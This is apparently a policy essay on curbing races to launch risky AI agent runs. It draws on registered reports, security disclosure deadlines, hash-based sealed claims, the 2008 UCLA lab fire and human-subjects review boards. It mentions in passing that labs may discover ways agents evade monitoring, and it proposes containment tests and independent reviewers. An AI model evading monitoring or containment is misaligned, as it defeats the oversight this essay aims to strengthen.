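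The rule reduces G, the value of starting now, by removing part of the reward for being first. It doesn't change a team's curiosity or how the team judges the danger. It could also make some teams hurry, because a team with a year of work left when its rival publishes would have to finish in six months.

Large AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR have a weaker version. They tell reviewers not to penalize papers for omitting comparisons with work released shortly before the deadline. But frontier labs often announce their most famous results on their own websites, and journalists have made no commitment to cover the second lab equally.

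### Accepting a study before its results exist

A journal can also decide on a paper before anyone has done the experiment. In the process described by Chambers and Tzavella (2022) in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, researchers first submit their question, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers may ask for changes, and if they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. The researchers then do the work and submit the full paper. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the evidence supports their conclusions, but editors can't reject the paper because the results are dull. Three psychology journals first offered these registered reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals now do, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

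*An Excess of Positive Results* compares 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so they probably left many failures unpublished or adjusted their analyses until something worked. Part of the gap may also arise because researchers who are guaranteed publication can risk testing less likely ideas, and because careful researchers may prefer registered reports.

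Registered reports also seem to be of better quality. Chambers and Tzavella describe an experiment in which 353 scientists rated them as more rigorous than ordinary papers and about equally novel and creative. In a separate check of 35 registered reports with open data and code, other researchers could reproduce the results of 57%, compared with 31% in an earlier check of ordinary papers.

None of this measured racing or accidents. But a journal that has promised to publish a study should still publish it if a rival finishes first, so the team has less reason to hurry. Registered reports also avoid a problem with Breit's fission committee, which could record a date only for a finished paper. A team that postpones an agent run can still record a date for its plan. Researchers already register approved plans in a public archive, sometimes under a temporary embargo that keeps rivals from reading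 them.

An AI version could require the team to submit its question, the number of agents, their tools, and the containment tests they must pass before launch. Reviewers would judge the tests as well as the science. If a test failed and the team cancelled the run, the journal would publish the plan and the failure as a full paper. This would reduce the value of starting early. It would also make p, the team's estimate of the danger, more accurate, because outsiders would examine the containment while there was still time to fix it.

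Registered reports work best when researchers have a definite hypothesis, but a lab that trains a much larger model often wants to see what the model can do. In medicine, researchers can also have to satisfy both a journal and an ethics committee that each want changes to the same plan. The first review typically adds several months, and a lab that objects to three weeks of checks won't accept that delay, so the reviewers would have to be much faster.

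### Waiting for a repair

Computer security researchers have long had a way to delay publication without losing credit. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program could become famous by announcing it at once, but criminals could then use the flaw before anyone fixed it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's makers privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. Some makers pay a reward called a bug bounty. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, describes coordinated disclosure as an exchange in which the finder provides insight and keeps quiet, and the makers respond quickly and name the finder.

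Google Project Zero (2019), a team that searches for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw it finds. If they fix it in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users can install it first. If they don't, the team publishes at the deadline, unless a fix is due within two weeks. Google's researchers previously set no deadline, and after more than ten years, many fixes still took over six months and some never came.

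Makers usually meet the deadline. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before a repair was available. After the team began allowing the two-week extension in 2015, makers repaired 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% during the extension, which suggests that many of them time their repairs to the deadline. One company became 40% faster at responding over seven years. These figures come from Project Zero itself, and they may make the system as a whole look better than it is, because some makers repair flaws found by Google before those found by researchers who set no deadline.

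In July 2025 Google Project Zero began to publish a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw to a product's maker. The notice names the maker, the product and the dates but doesn't describe the flaw (Willis, 2025), so anyone can see which makers are late with a fix. On 3 November 2026 the team's *Reporting Transparency* listed six overdue flaws from that year, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

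An AI lab that learns how agents can evade monitoring could disclose it the way security researchers disclose flaws, by telling other labs privately, publishing a dated notice, and releasing the details after 90 days. This would warn the other labs and let the finder keep the credit. But security researchers agree to delay publication only after they have found the flaw and already know the answer, so we can infer little from their patience about whether curious people would postpone an experiment.

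AI has also made the wait less useful. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues that silence protects users much less now that attackers can ask a model to find the same flaw. Madhavapeddy (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that within minutes of his posting a repair to a program he maintains, somebody was testing his web server for exactly that flaw. He then found that his own agents could discover the flaw when he told them only roughly what it concerned.

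Researchers independently find the same flaws often enough to affect large projects. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and a second firm, Wiz, found it separately, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI then drew up a five-stage plan for such cases that lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026). In November Anthropic shortened its waiting period for disclosing flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

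Repairs have not kept up with reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, so we can't compare this rate directly with Project Zero's record. But volunteers maintain much of this software, and a shorter deadline doesn't give them more time to make repairs.

### Sealed claims

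Two AI companies have tried to claim a discovery publicly without revealing it. By April 2026, Anthropic's researchers had found thousands of security flaws with a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and software makers had repaired fewer than 1% of them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave hashes for some of the flaws it could not describe. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but changing even one letter would produce a different hash. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can therefore check that it already existed in April. The researchers promised to release each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

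Google used a more elaborate method. Craig Gidney, one of its researchers, had found a way for a quantum computer to attack a common kind of encryption with about a tenth of the computing resources previously needed. Some people thought publishing it would help attackers. In March 2026, he and his colleagues instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that somebody has a solution without learning what it is. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* presents this as a way to support the resource estimate without revealing the attack.

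The secret lasted two months. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, reports that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out a similar method from the Google team's earlier papers and slightly improved one part of it. Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly. The announcement drew attention to the problem, and rivals could search with more confidence because they knew a solution existed. The sealed claim did protect Google's priority, since Gidney could congratulate Schrottenloher on being the first to match a result that everyone knew Google already had.

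Sealed claims could therefore help a lab that has finished a risky result and wants to delay its release, but they could also start a race. OpenAI launched its Navier–Stokes agents within about a day of hearing a rumour, and a public statement that a rival had solved the problem would have been a stronger provocation. A lab could avoid starting a race by publishing only the hash, without naming the problem. It would then have to reveal the claim behind every hash eventually, because otherwise it could seal a hundred guesses and reveal only the correct one.

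### Credit for faults and cancelled runs

Nobody becomes famous for three weeks of tests that find nothing, but a lab could at least reward the tests that find something. It could name the engineer who discovers a containment fault and count the discovery towards promotion, as it would count a paper. Suppose the checks have a chance q of finding a fault, and finding one is worth C to the team. The team then starts at once only when

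G > p × s × H + q × C

In the first section's example, a team that wrongly put the chance of a breach at one in ten thousand expected only $100,000 of harm, so it started early to gain $300,000. Suppose the checks have an even chance of finding a fault, and the credit for finding one is worth $500,000. That adds $250,000 to the expected value of waiting, bringing it to $350,000, so the team waits. The team still misjudges the danger, but the credit gives it a selfish reason to look for faults.

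Rewards for finding faults also attract bad reports. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 after a flood of AI-written ones that described crashes and even functions that did not exist. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says later reports were much better, but many were duplicates or described ordinary bugs that did not affect security. An AI lab should therefore give credit only for faults that a second person has reproduced.

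Rewarding people for cancelling a run is harder, because an engineer could propose a reckless run and then take credit for dropping it. Registered plans would make such gaming difficult, since reviewers would already have agreed that the run was worth doing.

The evidence for changing scientists' rewards is generally limited. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* reviews 105 studies of reforms meant to make research more reliable. Only nine of the studies concerned rewards and incentives, and only five of the 105 were randomised experiments.

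Scientific societies can also take credit away. In December 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science withheld an honour from Patrick Harran, a chemist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), because a research assistant had died after a fire in his laboratory. A former head of the American Chemical Society's safety division said young chemists would now realise that a serious accident could deprive them of a medal. The same fire led to the best available study of how much safety rules burden researchers.

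### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheri Sangji, aged 23, was drawing a liquid that catches fire in air into a syringe when the plunger came out. She was wearing a synthetic sweater and no lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

The university responded with stricter rules. It trained 21,789 people in safety in 2012, up from 3,327 in 2007, and carried out about 4,500 inspections, up from 1,100 in 2008. Some inspections were now unannounced. Laboratories had to write procedures for handling about 1,000 chemicals. Prosecutors charged Harran in 2011, and he could have gone to prison for up to four and a half years. He later agreed to teach, do community service and pay $10,000. The case cost the university more than $24.5 million, according to *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026).

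In *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023) asked whether chemists published less as a result. They followed 592 University of California laboratories from 2004 to 2017. Of these, 512 did experiments with chemicals or biological material. The other 80 did only theory and computing, so the new rules hardly affected them. The researchers compared how output changed in the two groups, because it might have changed after 2008 for reasons unrelated to the fire, such as funding.

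The experimental laboratories fell behind by about 0.28 papers a year, or 3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Highly cited papers did not clearly fall either. For comparison, other studies found that scientists publish about 15% less after unexpectedly losing equipment and 20% less after losing a very productive and helpful collaborator. Output dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recovered, perhaps because chemists got used to the rules and the safety office simplified its forms. However, this dip could also have been due to chance.

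Galasso and colleagues explain this with a model in which a scientist divides her effort between research and safety. At her best choice,

research = 1 − ρ × safety

where ρ measures how much safety work gets in the way of research. If ρ is 0.1, raising safety from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces research from 0.98 to 0.95, a fall of about 3%. If precautions prevent disruption and make it easier to recruit people, ρ can even be negative, and research rises. The small fall in papers suggests that ρ is close to zero in chemistry. It could be larger in AI, where three weeks of checks would add 15% to a 20-week project.

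### Whether conduct changed or only paperwork

UCLA had safety inspections before the fire, but nothing happened to people who ignored the inspectors. In October 2008 the university's safety officers faulted Harran's laboratory over protective clothing, but nobody corrected the problem, according to Physics Today's *How can we improve lab safety in academia*. State investigators later found that the safety office knew staff in virtually every laboratory worked without lab coats and accepted this as "part of the culture".

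Some evidence suggests that conduct changed afterwards. Galasso and colleagues looked up which chemicals appeared in the papers of 42 experimental laboratories at UCLA. The eight that had relied most on dangerous chemicals published about 1.2 fewer papers a year involving them, compared with the other laboratories, and most of the drop concerned flammable chemicals. They also used fewer dangerous chemicals that were new to UCLA, and their most hazardous projects stayed closer to their earlier work. This is a very small sample, however. The eight laboratories' use of flammable chemicals largely recovered after 2015, perhaps because they had learned to handle the chemicals safely or had stopped worrying.

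The study can't separate the effects of the new rules from those of the fear of prosecution, because both began soon after the fire. The two affect different parts of risk appetite. Fear of prosecution raises s, the share of the damage that a scientist takes into account, because some of it now falls on her. Inspections and training reduce the real chance of an accident even if her attitude stays the same, as long as people comply. The researchers also had no data on injuries, so they measured the drawbacks of the changes but not how many people they protected.

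### Review of experiments on people

Medical researchers must get approval from people outside the team before they begin. This rule arose from abuses. From 1932 to 1972, doctors of the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure. After the press exposed the study, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions to have review boards to receive federal funding for research on people. A board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. Members may not vote on a study in which they have a conflict of interest.

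Unlike the team, the members of such a board won't get credit for the discovery, and they are probably less curious about the answer, so G shrinks to the benefit for patients and the public. They also have a duty to consider harm to the participants, which raises s.

Ethics review can take a lot of staff time even for low-risk studies. Health researchers who ran one such study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported in 2006 that their staff had spent about 4,680 hours on ethics review. One clinic's board exempted the study from review, while another rejected it as too risky. The benefits of review are much harder to measure, because nobody can count the abuses that boards prevent. Boards also mostly read plans and consent forms and seldom watch experiments, so a researcher can get a plan approved and then not follow it.

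An AI lab could give the final decision on a large agent run to a reviewer who gains nothing from the result. The reviewer would hold no shares in the company, would not be credited as an author, and would receive the same pay whether or not the run went ahead. The outside evaluators who now work in some labs are independent enough for this, but they mainly inspect and publish rather than approve runs. Because safety forms can go unread, the reviewer should watch the containment tests or repeat some of them.

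Such a reviewer would probably be too cautious, since people would blame her for an accident but never for a discovery that didn't happen. A deadline would limit the delay. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a security flaw publishes when the deadline passes, but an AI lab shouldn't launch a run merely because nobody has reviewed it. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the decision could go to a second reviewer.

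### Money, secrecy and work that moves elsewhere

Protecting credit does little for a lab that mainly wants revenue. PLOS can offer scooped biologists the publication they want in a good journal, but it can't win back customers a company has lost to a rival. Schemes for sharing credit should therefore work best for experiments that no product depends on, and for the researchers who propose a run rather than the executives who pay for it. Liability would also influence the executives, because it costs the company money.

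Secrecy makes both kinds of remedy harder to enforce. Project Zero's register works partly because outsiders can check whether a program's makers have fixed it, but they can't check whether a lab tested its containment. A hash proves that a document existed on a certain date, not that its contents are true. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it about flaws that it would not describe. Even with the zero-knowledge proof, an outside researcher found bugs in Google's code that would have let it accept false claims. A lab could answer some of these doubts by sending its test records to an outside evaluator as it made them, before anyone knew the run's outcome.

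Strict rules can also push work to places where they don't apply. In January 2012 Facebook changed the posts shown to about 689,000 users, without telling them, to learn whether other people's emotions would affect their own. Two of the three researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's review board decided that it was outside the board's authority because Facebook had run the experiment. This could have happened without anyone intending to avoid review. An AI lab could likewise leave a risky run to a contractor or to a branch in another country. A rule that covers only the lab's own premises would miss such a run. To cover it, the rule would have to apply to whoever controls the model, wherever the agents run.
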